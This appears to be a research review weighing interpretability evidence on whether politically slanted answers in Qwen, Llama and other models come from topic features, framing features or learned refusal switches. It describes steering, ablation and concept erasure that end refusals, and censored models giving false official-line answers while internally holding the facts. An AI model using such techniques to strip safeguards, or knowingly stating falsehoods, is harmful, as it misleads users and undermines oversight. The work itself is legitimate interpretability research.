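| The label lists dissent and persecution | Expected | Surprising, unless the feature produces the official view without responding to it |
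| Matching features in other runs cover North Korea or Cuba | Expected, if repression is the subject | Surprising |
| Subtracting the feature ends a refusal | Expected | Possible, but a framing feature need not control refusals |
| Adding the feature brings out the official line | Expected, because Qwen has learned to answer that way | Expected |
| The "debt trap" feature responds to critics' vocabulary but makes Qwen praise Chinese lending | Expected | Possible only if the feature responds to one view and produces another |
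| The Taiwan and Hong Kong features bring out official statements after a question about something else | Expected for Hong Kong, where Qwen's usual answer is official, but less so for Taiwan, where it is mixed | Expected |

The topic explanation accounts for what activates the features better than the ideological explanation does, and the two account for the features' effects on the output about equally well. This doesn't settle which explanation is right, because labels are poor evidence of a feature's effect on the output.

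To count as a framing feature, a feature has to push the model toward one political view more than the topic does by itself. Steering the CCP alignment feature produces the official line, but unsteered Qwen also gives the official line when asked about Hong Kong's democratic status, even though the words "Hong Kong" aren't ideological. If producing one political view were enough, regardless of what activates the feature, then a feature that only brings up the subject more strongly could also qualify in a model that has learned an official answer. The published experiments don't compare the effect of steering with the effect of the topic alone.

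### Steering on questions about other countries

Jiralerspong and Bricken checked whether the features were more general than their names suggest. They steered Qwen with the CCP alignment feature on questions about controversies in other countries, and report that the output turned to the Communist Party in every case. They conclude that the feature isn't a general propaganda feature, which seems right, because a general one should have made Qwen defend the other country's government. But a topic feature for Chinese politics would also have turned the output to the Communist Party.

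The Llama examples are more striking. Without steering, Llama responded to "Describe India" with an ordinary account of India's geography, history and economy. Steered with the American exceptionalism feature at +10, it wrote that the United States is "a global superpower, a melting pot of cultures" and a beacon of freedom. The results were much the same for "Describe Italy" at +5 and "Describe China" at +4.

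These outputs rule out a general feature for national pride, which would have produced praise of India, but they could still come from a feature for the United States as a topic. Amplifying Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude talk about the bridge regardless of the question, so amplifying a United States feature enough should make Llama talk about the United States.

The praise may come from Llama's usual way of describing the United States. When Jiralerspong and Bricken asked the unsteered model for its opinion of the country, it also used the phrase "melting pot" and mentioned innovation, a strong military and one of the world's largest economies. The steered text about India repeats these points but leaves out the unsteered answer's paragraph on the country's problems. A framing feature could have removed that paragraph, but at such high strengths Llama kept repeating the same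 few phrases about the military and the economy, so it may not have reached the problems.

The strengths are also far outside normal use, since +10 adds ten times the feature's highest recorded activation. At +0.5, Llama still answered the question it was asked.

The results of steering at +0.5 point slightly toward a topic feature. The question about the pinnacle of human achievement doesn't name a country, but steering made the United States the main subject of the answer. When the question already named the United States, the same steering had less effect, and the answer still included inequality and criticism of American wars. A topic feature should behave like this, since it has little to add once the topic is present.

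However, the average rating over 30 questions about the United States kept rising with steering strength, even though the questions were already about that country. This is the best evidence that the American feature carries a view, though some of the rise could come from the repetitive style of strongly steered text. A comparison with a plain "United States" feature would show how much of the rise comes from the topic.

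### Most exclusive features have nothing to do with politics

The political features are a tiny part of what the comparison assigned to each model. These are the numbers for the first 5% run:

| | Qwen's part | Llama's part |
|---|---|---|
| Features reserved for the model | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Features that still activated | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Of these, features with a usable label | 5,129 | 4,133 |
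| Flagged by Claude as important | 251 | 351 |
| Flagged for violence or physical harm | 60 | 96 |
| Flagged for sexual content | 46 | 141 |
| Flagged for hacking | 51 | 35 |
| Political features that the researchers list | 6 | 3 |
| Political features with a clear steering effect | 4 | 1 |

Five features out of 9,262 with usable labels is about one in 1,850. Nearly all the flagged features concern general safety subjects such as drugs, violence and medical misinformation. The researchers' thematic categories don't include politics, so the political features are probably among the few dozen under "other".

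Many of the safety features also appear in both models' parts. The paper gives six pairs with similar labels, for hacking, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The comparison of GPT-OSS with DeepSeek produced duplicates on the same six subjects. When the researchers tried prompts that should involve these features, both models in each comparison refused in similar ways. The researchers suggest that the models may produce the same behavior through different internal mechanisms. If so, a feature can be exclusive to one model's internal representation without producing any difference a user would notice.

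Earlier crosscoder comparisons in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication for interpretability research, had a similar result. The interpretable "exclusive" features of the two models activated in similar contexts.

The top exclusivity score doesn't separate political features from ordinary ones either. The paper lists a random sample of 12 features that scored 5, and none of them is political. Those from Llama's part include hiking trails, severe winter weather, travel advice and the word "into" in descriptions of change. Those from Qwen's part include leap years, dowries, the phrase "building materials" and Django, a tool for building websites. Qwen and Llama can both discuss hiking trails, so the top score for "CCP alignment" doesn't by itself show that the feature reflects anything distinctive about Chinese models.

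### The researchers' reply

Jiralerspong and Bricken answer that the duplication doesn't extend to ideology. They found no feature for Chinese government narratives in Llama's part and none promoting American exceptionalism in Qwen's part. All six political features in Qwen's part concern China, and all three in Llama's part concern the United States. If each feature were equally likely to land in either part, the chance that all nine would match their model's home country would be 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512.

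This is a good argument that the division isn't pure noise, but the odds are less impressive than they look, because features on related subjects aren't independent and the researchers listed the interesting features knowing what they hoped to find. Still, the other runs show the same division, with Taiwan and the South China Sea on Qwen's side and favorable comparisons of the United States on Llama's.

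But the division is by subject rather than by political view. Qwen's part includes Falun Gong and Llama's includes the history of Native Americans, and neither subject is flattering to the model's home government. The lending feature's label concerns criticism of Chinese loans. A model trained on more text about its home country's politics could have more detailed features for those subjects, whatever opinions it also learned.

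The reply is also about the wrong kind of duplicate. Since the Qwen feature's label is about human rights and dissent, its counterpart in Llama's part would also be a feature about human rights and dissent in China. Turning up that feature in Llama might produce criticism of Beijing, because Llama has learned different answers. Nobody would then call it a feature for Chinese government narratives, even if it responded to the same texts as Qwen's. The published lists don't include such a feature, but they cover only a small selection of Llama's part, and a counterpart could also be among the roughly 118,000 shared features.

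### Ratings that mix topic and view

The scale Claude used to rate Qwen's answers is also unsuited to distinguishing a topic feature from a framing feature, because it combines refusals and propaganda in one score. A feature that only responds to sensitive topics could lower the score by ending refusals, even if it represents no political view. The same standard would count many of Claude Sonnet 4's refusals to write protest material about China as alignment with Beijing.

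The American scale doesn't have this problem with refusals, but its score can change when an answer's subject changes and its view doesn't. When Llama answers a question about the greatest nation by listing five countries other than the United States, it gets a low score for American exceptionalism. If steering only adds the United States to the answer, the score is likely to rise.

### What mostly English text can reveal

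Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoder on web pages and chatbot conversations that were mostly in English. Some of the text was in other languages, since the samples that their program failed to align included a few in Korean and Chinese. Chinese government statements about Xinjiang or Tibet are mostly in Chinese, and English writing about these places is mostly by foreign journalists, scholars and activists.

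Topic and view are hard to separate in the training text. Suppose it contains 1,000 passages about Xinjiang, 950 that criticize the government and 50 that defend it. The passages that most strongly activated a pure topic feature would be mostly critical, so a labelling model would write something about persecution, much like the feature's actual label. A separate feature for the official view would help reconstruct only 50 passages, so training would be unlikely to produce one. A crosscoder trained on equal amounts of both kinds of text might divide the subject into features differently.

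With the Hong Kong feature at +3, Qwen switched to Chinese and produced an official-sounding anniversary statement. So the feature's decoder vector is connected to Chinese-language official prose, even though the crosscoder's mostly English training data included little of it. The vector may contain the official framing. Qwen could also have learned about Hong Kong's political status mostly from Chinese official texts, and continue in their style when steered strongly enough toward the subject.

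### Why a dictionary might capture a topic or a slogan

Two general findings about sparse autoencoders give some reason to expect topic features. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that the training objective is the same as that of a topic model, a statistical method that describes each document as a mixture of themes. In their version, a document's activation D is a sum of theme directions, each with its own strength, plus noise. Finding the most probable strengths then means minimizing

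‖D − W·a‖² / (2σ²) + β·‖a‖₁

Here W contains the theme directions, a lists their strengths, σ is the size of the noise, and β determines how strongly the method penalizes using many themes. The formula is the original sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error plus its penalty. A similar derivation covers the versions that keep a fixed number of features. Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are thematic components and that single features may be poorly suited to steering.

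This doesn't rule out a framing feature. In a topic model, a theme is a group of terms that tend to occur together, as "reunification", "separatist forces" and "one China" often do. With enough official text, the method could learn a theme for Beijing's position. The CCP alignment feature also steers well across 30 questions, which is more than one would expect from a single feature on Girrbach and Akata's account.

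A second problem is that a dictionary may learn a recurring phrase instead of the view that the phrase usually accompanies. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show how this can happen with text that contains step-by-step reasoning. They split an activation into a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a part that varies with how the writer expresses the reasoning:

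h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of the cue, g is spread at random over n other directions, and a and b are the strengths of the two parts. With a sparsity penalty of λ, the share of the varied part that survives is on average at most

√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

If λ is half of b, then for n = 16, u is 1 and at most 48% of the varied part survives. For n = 100, u is 2.5 and at most 1.4% survives. The cue is much easier to keep because it always lies in the same direction. In politics, the cue could be the phrase "an inalienable part of China", and the varied part would be the underlying position, which writers can argue for in hundreds of ways.

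Ma and colleagues describe this as a simplified model that motivates their experiments, which tested real features in six language models. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. They found the words that activated each feature most and inserted a few of those words into unrelated text. This alone significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

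They then examined 248 of the features that didn't respond to inserted words. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature was detecting. It then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not activate it. It had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of explanations.

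The standard was strict, and reasoning is probably harder to capture in a single direction than a position on Taiwan is. Some features also look politically one-sided, such as the ones Tam found in Llama for a single party's talking points. Testing those features on paraphrased tweets would show whether they respond to the argument or to the party's favorite phrases.

### Crossing topic with framing

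The most direct way to tell an ideological feature from a feature for its topic is to vary the topic and the position separately. Researchers could write texts for both sides of the Taiwan dispute and of a comparable one, such as Catalonia. One set would state Beijing's position that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China, and the position in Spain's constitution that the nation's unity is indissoluble. The other set would state the positions of Taipei and the Catalan separatists. All the texts should match in length, formality and the names they mention, so that only the topic and the position differ.

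Averaging a feature's activation over each group of texts gives four numbers, from which two effects follow:

Topic effect = average of the two Taiwan groups − average of the two Catalonia groups

Beijing-specific framing = (Beijing's side − Taipei's side) − (Madrid's side − the separatists' side)

The second formula subtracts the difference for Catalonia because a feature might respond to any central government's claim over a region. The following activations are invented, to show what four different features would look like:

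| What the feature represents | Taiwan: Beijing's side | Taiwan: Taipei's side | Catalonia: Madrid's side | Catalonia: separatists' side | Topic effect | Beijing-specific framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's status | 6.0 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Beijing's position | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Any government's claim to a region | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
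| Opposition to Beijing | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.1 | −4.8 |

All four features respond to Taiwan texts of some kind, and a label written from any feature's strongest examples could mention Taiwan. The second formula distinguishes the feature for Beijing's position from a topic feature. Comparing Taiwan texts with Catalonia texts couldn't do this, because the feature also has a topic effect of 3.2.

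The last row is plausible because the words "dissent" and "persecution" in the real label fit it well. Qwen might have a feature that responds to criticism of the Chinese government, and might have learned to answer such criticism with the official line. Steering the feature would then produce the published results, even though it responds to the opposite of what its name implies.

This measurement doesn't need many texts. If activations within each group have a standard deviation of 2, then 20 texts per group give the framing measure a standard error of 2 × 2/√20, or about 0.9. A result of 4.8 would then be clearly different from zero, but a result of 0.2 would not.

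The same design works for the American feature. One set of texts would argue that the United States leads the world in science, health or democracy, and a second set would argue that it lags behind. Matching texts would make both arguments about France. A feature for American exceptionalism should be active only on the first set, whereas a feature for the United States should be active on the first and second. If praise of France also activates the feature, the feature probably represents national superiority in general. The steering results for India are evidence against that, but they only show how the feature affects the model's output, not which texts activate it.

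### Slogans and missed examples

Ma and colleagues' method provides two more checks. Researchers could insert "an inalienable part of China" into an article about cycling, and if the feature becomes strongly active, it is detecting the phrase. They could also rewrite Beijing's argument without any of its stock phrases. The feature should stay active on the rewritten text if it represents the framing, and become inactive if it only detects slogans. Because official phrasing is so fixed in Chinese, both checks should use Chinese as well as English texts.

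A feature can also be inactive on a text for reasons unrelated to politics. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that most strongly activated a feature, and measured how often the feature was active on them. They tested a dictionary of 1 million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human raters judged 79% of the new texts that didn't activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of real examples held back as a check, so poor imitation doesn't explain the failures.

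A feature that is inactive on one speech from Taipei may respond only to pro-Beijing texts, or it may miss many texts about Taiwan, whichever side they take. In some cases, the cause of such misses is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one. For example, a mathematics feature may be inactive when an algebra feature is active. The first 5% run has separate Taiwan and Hong Kong features, which could activate in place of the CCP alignment feature. The crossed design also helps here, because missing a subject should lower the activation for both sides of a dispute. Repeating the test with Xinjiang, Tibet and press freedom would show whether a feature misses one subject or responds to one side on many.

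Crossed texts would also improve the labels. Jiralerspong and Bricken could replace the ten random passages in their detection test with ten that take the opposite view of the same subject. If a topic feature had a label about Beijing's position, the label would then score well below the 80% required for it to be usable, because the feature would be active on passages from both sides.

### Comparing the feature with its own topic

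To learn how a feature affects the model's answers, which the activation test can't show, researchers need to steer the model along several directions of equal length and compare the results. One direction should be random, and another should be a plain topic direction, which they can calculate as the average activation on all the Taiwan texts minus the average on all the Catalonia texts. Because both sides are equally represented in the texts, this direction should contain little of either side's view.

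Suppose that Qwen gives the official line in 10 of 30 answers without steering. These invented counts show how the two explanations would differ:

| Direction added | Official answers if the feature is for a topic | Official answers if the feature is for a framing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Random | 10 | 10 |
| Plain topic direction | 22 | 11 |
| CCP alignment feature | 23 | 23 |

The paper reports only the kind of steering result in the last row, which is the same in both cases. Steering with the plain topic direction would tell them apart. If it works nearly as well as steering with the CCP alignment feature, there is little reason to think that the feature represents a view as well as the topic.

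Researchers could also remove the topic from the feature and steer with the remainder. If t is the topic direction, with length 1, and d is the feature's decoder vector, the remainder is

d' = d − (d·t)t

For example, let the topic direction t be (1, 0, 0) and the feature direction d be (0.8, 0.6, 0). Removing the part of d that lies along t leaves (0, 0.6, 0), which would be scaled back up to length 1 before steering. If steering with this remainder still makes the model express Beijing's position, the feature contains more than the topic. If it has no effect, the topic probably caused the original effect.

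Ablation would show whether the CCP alignment feature affects the model's ordinary answers. Researchers could remove that feature in some runs and an equally active feature for China in others, following Liu and Deng's use of matched features.

Raters should record separately whether each answer is a refusal, whether it discusses the topic and whose position it takes. Including questions that Qwen normally answers in a balanced way would also help, because the trained response is weaker there and leaves more room for a real framing feature to affect the answer. The feature's strength should stay at or below 1, within its normal range.

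Running a few hundred short texts and steering the answers to 30 questions along four directions would take much less computing than Jiralerspong and Bricken used. They needed about a day on three H100 processors to collect the activations for each pair of models, and another day on one H100 to train each crosscoder. They have published the training code. Most of the work would be writing texts that people on both sides of each dispute accept as fair statements of their position.

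## Do official-line answers come from a narrative feature or from a learned switch?

Other researchers have studied individual Chinese models to try to work out how a sensitive question leads to an official answer. The slant could come from a framing feature that represents the government's account. It could also come from a learned switch, a response-control feature that causes a refusal or a standard official paragraph when a topic feature triggers it.

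Disabling a learned switch should stop the trained response in every form, including refusals, whereas disabling a narrative feature should remove the official account but could leave the model still refusing.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Greg Frank's March 2026 study of nine open-weight models, makes the most detailed case for a learned switch. Frank distinguishes detection, whether a model's activations represent a question as sensitive, from routing, how the model gets from that representation to a particular kind of answer.

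### Why sensitive topics are easy to detect

Frank wrote 24 questions on six subjects (Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the party, Hong Kong, and COVID-19) and paired each with a control question on a subject unrelated to the party. A probe separated the two sets perfectly in all nine models, at every layer he tried. This does not establish that the models have a special detector for censored topics, because in Qwen3-8B, probes of the same kind also separated food from technology perfectly and could fit the 48 questions even after Frank shuffled their labels at random.

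The reason is geometric. On a sheet of paper, a straight line can split any three points that aren't in a row into any two groups. With three dimensions, a flat surface can do the same for four points, and d dimensions are enough for d + 1 points. So 47 dimensions are enough to split 48 questions into any two groups, and Qwen3-8B's activations have 4,096.

A harder test is to train the probe on five subjects and try it on the sixth. Accuracy was between 93.8% and 100% in the eight models Frank tested this way, compared with about 50%, or chance, when the labels were shuffled. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, an American model, scored 99%, so Chinese models aren't the only ones that represent these subjects as a group.

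The test is small, since Hong Kong and COVID-19 contributed only two questions each, including the controls. Frank also picked each model's best layer after seeing the results. GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 94.8% at its best layer but 78.8% over a fixed band of middle layers. Because the controls were about other subjects, a probe that had only learned to recognize Chinese politics would also pass the test, so the result is evidence of a broad topic feature but not of a political view.

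### The same topic, different answers

Four models with similar probe scores gave very different answers to the same questions in Chinese. Human reviewers coded 32 answers from each, and an answer could fall into more than one category:

| Model | Accurate | Official line | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
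| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

A second reviewer mostly agreed with the first about which answers followed the official line, but much less about which were evasive. The table is good evidence that detecting a topic doesn't determine the answer. It is consistent with a learned switch, but also with Qwen and DeepSeek having a framing feature that GLM lacked.

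The same model could answer differently depending on the language of the question. GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's English questions, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese it refused 3 of 16 questions, on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong, and many of its other answers were slanted. The model clearly had the information, so something about the Chinese questions must have kept that information out of its answers.

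The models also differed in which prompts they refused. Chinese models refused even the neutral question of what happened at Tiananmen Square, while Phi-4-mini refused only provocatively worded prompts, such as one calling Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator. A topic trigger explains the Chinese pattern well, because the neutral question has no slant that a framing feature could respond to.

Frank's example of detection without routing is Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Probes could detect the political topic, but the model refused none of his political questions in English and only about 6% in Chinese. However, he gives no slant score for Yi, so it may have answered some of the questions with the official line.

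### What happened when Frank removed the political direction

Frank tested for an effect by removing the difference-of-means direction between the sensitive and control questions while four models answered. Three of them (GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini) gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers both before and after the removal. Out of 32 coded answers, accurate ones rose from 15 to 17, partly accurate ones rose from 5 to 7, and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. This is weak support for the study's claim that the intervention ends censorship and leads models to state the facts.

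Refusals give a clearer result, but only in Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek refused 2 of 48 questions and Phi refused 3, so there were few refusals to remove. Qwen refused 17 of 72. Frank reports that removing the political direction ended Qwen's refusals, while removing a sentiment, formality or random direction changed its refusal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points.

The breadth of the direction also mattered. A direction that Frank built from Tiananmen questions ended Qwen's refusals about Tiananmen, but one built from eight subjects together only lowered the overall refusal rate from 23.6% to about 18.4%. This suggests that Qwen has several triggers tied to particular topics rather than a single switch for everything the party dislikes.

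But Qwen didn't then tell the truth. It put Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen, and Waterloo in place of the Hundred Flowers Campaign, Mao's brief invitation to criticize the party in the 1950s. For comparison, Frank also removed Qwen's direction for refusing harmful requests:

| Qwen3-8B's answer | Political direction removed (96 answers) | Harmful-request refusal direction removed (48 answers) |
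|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Generic filler | 14% | 2% |
| Garbled | 19% | 15% |
| Refusal | 0% | 35% |
| Evasion | 1% | 23% |
| Partly accurate | 0% | 13% |
| Accurate | 1% | 0% |

The study's figure of 72% invented answers combines the first three rows, so it includes filler as well as false events and dates.

Frank thinks that Qwen's direction is mixed up with facts about Tiananmen, as one would expect, because he built it by subtracting the average of unrelated questions from the average of questions about Tiananmen. That gives a direction that is largely about Tiananmen. If he is right, the experiment stopped the refusals by removing the topic.

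The force of the intervention may also have contributed. Frank's version of ablation multiplies the part it removes by a factor α:

x' = x − α(x·d)d

If x·d is 3, ordinary ablation (α = 1) reduces it to 0, but α = 2 takes it to −3 and α = 5 to −12. Frank used values of α from 2 to 20 on Qwen, and most refusals remained at α = 2. These tests therefore pushed the model well past neutral, to the side opposite Tiananmen, which could explain the Pearl Harbor result.

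Jiralerspong and Bricken subtracted the "CCP alignment" feature from this same model and got a recognizable account of the crackdown. If the feature represented only the topic of Tiananmen, subtracting it should have removed that topic from the answer. Their feature therefore probably contains less of the topic than Frank's direction does, unless the results differ only because their steering was weaker.

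### Why the directions did not transfer

Frank also tried Qwen3-8B's political direction in GLM-4-9B. Its cosine similarity with GLM's own political direction was 0.004, and GLM's refusals went from 5 to 4 out of 48. He concludes that each developer's training produces its own routing. But he used the vector without translating it into GLM's coordinates, so the similarity would be close to zero even if both models represented the topic the same way. This was the only pair he could test, because the other models' activations have different numbers of dimensions.

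Comparing directions inside each model gives somewhat better evidence. In Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek, Phi and Yi, the political direction is almost at right angles to the one for refusing harmful requests, so political censorship in Qwen and DeepSeek doesn't seem to be just the ordinary refusal feature. In GLM, the two directions had a similarity of 0.93 in an early layer, but this fell to 0.16 when Frank used a broader set of questions to define the political direction.

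Such numbers also depend heavily on sample size. Yi's two directions seemed closely related, at 0.83, when measured with only eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, but the figure fell to 0.06 with 120 pairs.

### Reasoning that stops at once

Two studies from 2025 found a visible sign of something like a switch. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, between two markers. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, gave 1,455 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party to three Qwen2.5 models into which DeepSeek had distilled its larger R1. The models often closed the reasoning section without writing anything in it, which Cyberey and Evans call "thought suppression". They rarely did this with harmful or harmless requests:

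| Model size | Skipped reasoning: harmless | Skipped reasoning: harmful | Skipped reasoning: sensitive | Sensitive: skipped and refused | Sensitive: skipped and answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 3% | 2% | 60% | 25% | 35% |
| 7B | 2% | 5% | 75% | 31% | 44% |
| 32B | 2% | 3% | 75% | 42% | 33% |

The answers in the last column often followed the Chinese government's line. They tended to be about China's sovereignty, while the refusals were more often about controversial historical events or criticism of leaders. So the same early behavior came before both refusals and slanted answers, and the subject influenced which one followed.

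Cyberey and Evans then looked for a direction that predicts whether the model will start reasoning or skip it. Steering the 7B model against this direction made it reason again and also changed its position. As the steering got stronger, its answer about Taiwan's independence went from upholding the One-China principle, to calling the matter complex, to recognizing Taiwan as an independent nation. Nobody had labeled the direction with a view on Taiwan, which favors a learned switch, but the evidence is a set of examples without counts. Sensitive questions also had the highest values along the direction, so it may represent the topic as well.

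*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* gives reason to doubt that the missing reasoning is itself the cause. In a balanced sample of 300 responses from DeepSeek-R1-70B, the reasoning stopped at once in 96% of refusals, but only 60% of the responses where it stopped at once were refusals. If half the sample were refusals, the reasoning stopped at once in 144 of the 150 refusals and 96 of the 150 answers. Some of those 96 answers were brief and harmless, and others were long statements of the official position.

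The researchers also forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, and it refused only three. So the early stop looks more like a symptom of something that happens while the model processes the question than the cause of refusals. They also report that the stop raised a measure of the tendency to refuse, the model's raw score for "Sorry" minus its raw score for "Okay". With the stop, this difference was 3.43 times its value without it. But the ratio alone can't show that the measure rose, because a change from −1 to −3.43 gives the same ratio as a change from 1 to 3.43 and would make a refusal less likely.

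DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1-70B from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Meta's model didn't refuse the party-sensitive subjects, and DeepSeek's did, so later training can add political refusals to an American model. Such training may not add official content as readily. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, considered the same model for a study of false answers but dropped it because it produced falsehoods much less often than the original R1. They suspect this is because R1 was distilled into an uncensored Llama model. If refusals carry over more easily than false official claims, a single narrative feature is unlikely to cause both.

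The search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1-70B to remove its censorship. At full precision, the retrained model answered questions on all ten groups of party-sensitive topics that it refused after compression, which only rounded its weights to 8 bits. Rounding can't teach a model to refuse questions about Tiananmen, so the retraining must have left the refusal mechanism in place.

### Looking for the switch itself

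In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the parts of Qwen3-8B that turn a detected topic into a refusal. Using 120 pairs of sensitive and matched control questions, he measured how much less likely the ordinary answer to the control becomes when the question is sensitive. He then ran the model on a sensitive question but replaced one attention head's output with its output on the control. If that head helps cause the refusal, the drop in likelihood should shrink.

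The best of ten candidate heads, in a middle layer, closed about 1.1% of the gap. The opposite swap, which put the head's sensitive output into the control question, had an effect of about 0.3%. These effects are tiny, but none of 10,000 random comparisons matched them. The head attended mainly to the politically relevant word on sensitive questions and to punctuation on control questions. When Frank disabled the head, five of the six later heads he tested contributed less to a refusal.

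So the "switch" in Qwen is a small trigger followed by many amplifiers, which strengthen its signal. American models seem to have a similar arrangement for harmful requests. In Phi-4-mini, human raters counted 32 of 33 answers as refusals when only the trigger was disabled, and 8 of 33 when ten heads across several layers were disabled. Frank also found a trigger followed by amplifiers in Google's Gemma 2 2B, although intervening on a group of its heads barely changed its refusals. If political censorship in Qwen uses this kind of mechanism, post-training may only have had to connect new topics to it.

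Frank also steered Qwen3-8B along its sensitive-minus-control direction. Without steering, the model refused 9 of 120 questions, and 8 of those were about Tiananmen, the only one of 15 categories it refused consistently. Subtracting the direction gradually reduced the Tiananmen refusals to zero. Adding it made the model refuse questions in other categories too, at steering strengths that varied by subject.

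This experiment comes close to steering with a direction for the topic, a comparison missing from Jiralerspong and Bricken's study. Adding more of the topic brings out a trained response, but only the refusal counts are reliable. Human raters confirmed those on a sample, with an estimated accuracy of 96.8% for Qwen. The labels for evasive, slanted and factual answers came from AI judges and remain exploratory, so the experiment can't establish whether a topic direction also brings out the official line.

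### Erasing politics from two American models

In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) removed the broader concept of politics in general. They collected 3,600 prompts. Half came from tweets that authorities or the platform had taken down, and half were questions that Chinese models tend to censor, rewritten for six countries. They tested seven models on these prompts but erased the concept in only two small American models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B.

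The contrast between 150 politically sensitive prompts and 150 prompts about non-political taboos defines the concept. The method, LEACE, changes the activations so that no linear probe can distinguish the two groups, which requires both to have the same average. For example, if political prompts average (3, 1) and the others average (1, 1), LEACE has to remove the difference in the first number but can leave the second unchanged.

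Llama's refusal rate fell from 63.1% to 14.9%, and OLMo's from 21.0% to 9.4%. Many of these refusals must have depended on activations that mark a prompt as political. This is further evidence of a link from topic to refusal, this time in models with no Chinese post-training.

The size of the effect is uncertain, however. The same erasure made Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, stop working altogether, so it can damage more than the representation of politics. The refusal rate also leaves out irrelevant or nonsensical replies:

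refusal rate = full refusals / (full refusals + partial refusals + answers)

Without any erasure, 87% of Llama's replies to a reworded version of the prompts were failures of this kind. A lower refusal rate after erasure would mean little if these failures had also become common. Yadav and colleagues deliberately excluded slanted answers, so their study can't show whether erasing politics would remove an official narrative.

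### Classifying their own false answers

A model might give a slanted answer because it learned nothing else. Casademunt and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen3 model. They chose 90 questions that Qwen often answered falsely, covering 12 censored subjects, and used GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, to supply more than 1,500 facts for checking the answers. They then showed each Qwen model its own answers, presented as another model's work, and asked it to judge their accuracy. The Qwen models judged accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini.

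The result depended on whether the answer appeared to be the model's own. When the researchers asked the smaller model directly whether its last response contained anything inaccurate, it reported errors more often after true answers than after false ones. The larger model did better overall but more often reported errors in true answers. This suggests that the trained response is tied to the model's role as an assistant giving its own answer, and has less effect on its judgments about other texts.

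Casademunt and colleagues found similar evidence with probes, which they trained on ordinary statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. Each statement appeared twice, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to give false information. The probes also detected false answers about censored subjects, nearly as well as the classification prompt in the smaller model but less well in the larger one.

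So the model still contains at least part of the correct information when it answers falsely. The smaller model was further trained on general examples of honesty, and ten answers per question then brought out 73% of the facts, up from 26%. Since the examples contained nothing about the censored subjects, the additional facts must have come from what the model had already learned.

The classification test has some limits. The researchers left out answers with mixed scores, which are the hardest to judge. They also preferred questions that Qwen sometimes answered correctly, so the result may not hold for subjects on which Qwen never answers correctly. And a model could mark an answer as false because it sounds like a government statement, without comparing it with the facts.

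Because the models retain knowledge of the facts, ignorance cannot be the general explanation for their official-line answers. A framing feature is still possible, since a model can represent both the facts and the party's version of them. Qwen3-32B evidently has access to both, because in some of the texts it wrote during the study, a "Chinese AI" gave the official reply to a question and an "unbiased AI" gave a more factual one.

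### From refusals to slanted answers

The balance between refusals and slanted answers seems to have shifted in newer Qwen models. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* compares three generations on 16 questions in Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers from 1 for neutral to 5 for party talking points that deny established facts:

| Model | Released | Questions refused | Average slant of the answers |
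|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The same models scored about 1 on matching questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shooting of student protesters at Kent State University. A test that counted only refusals would have detected no problem with Qwen3.5.

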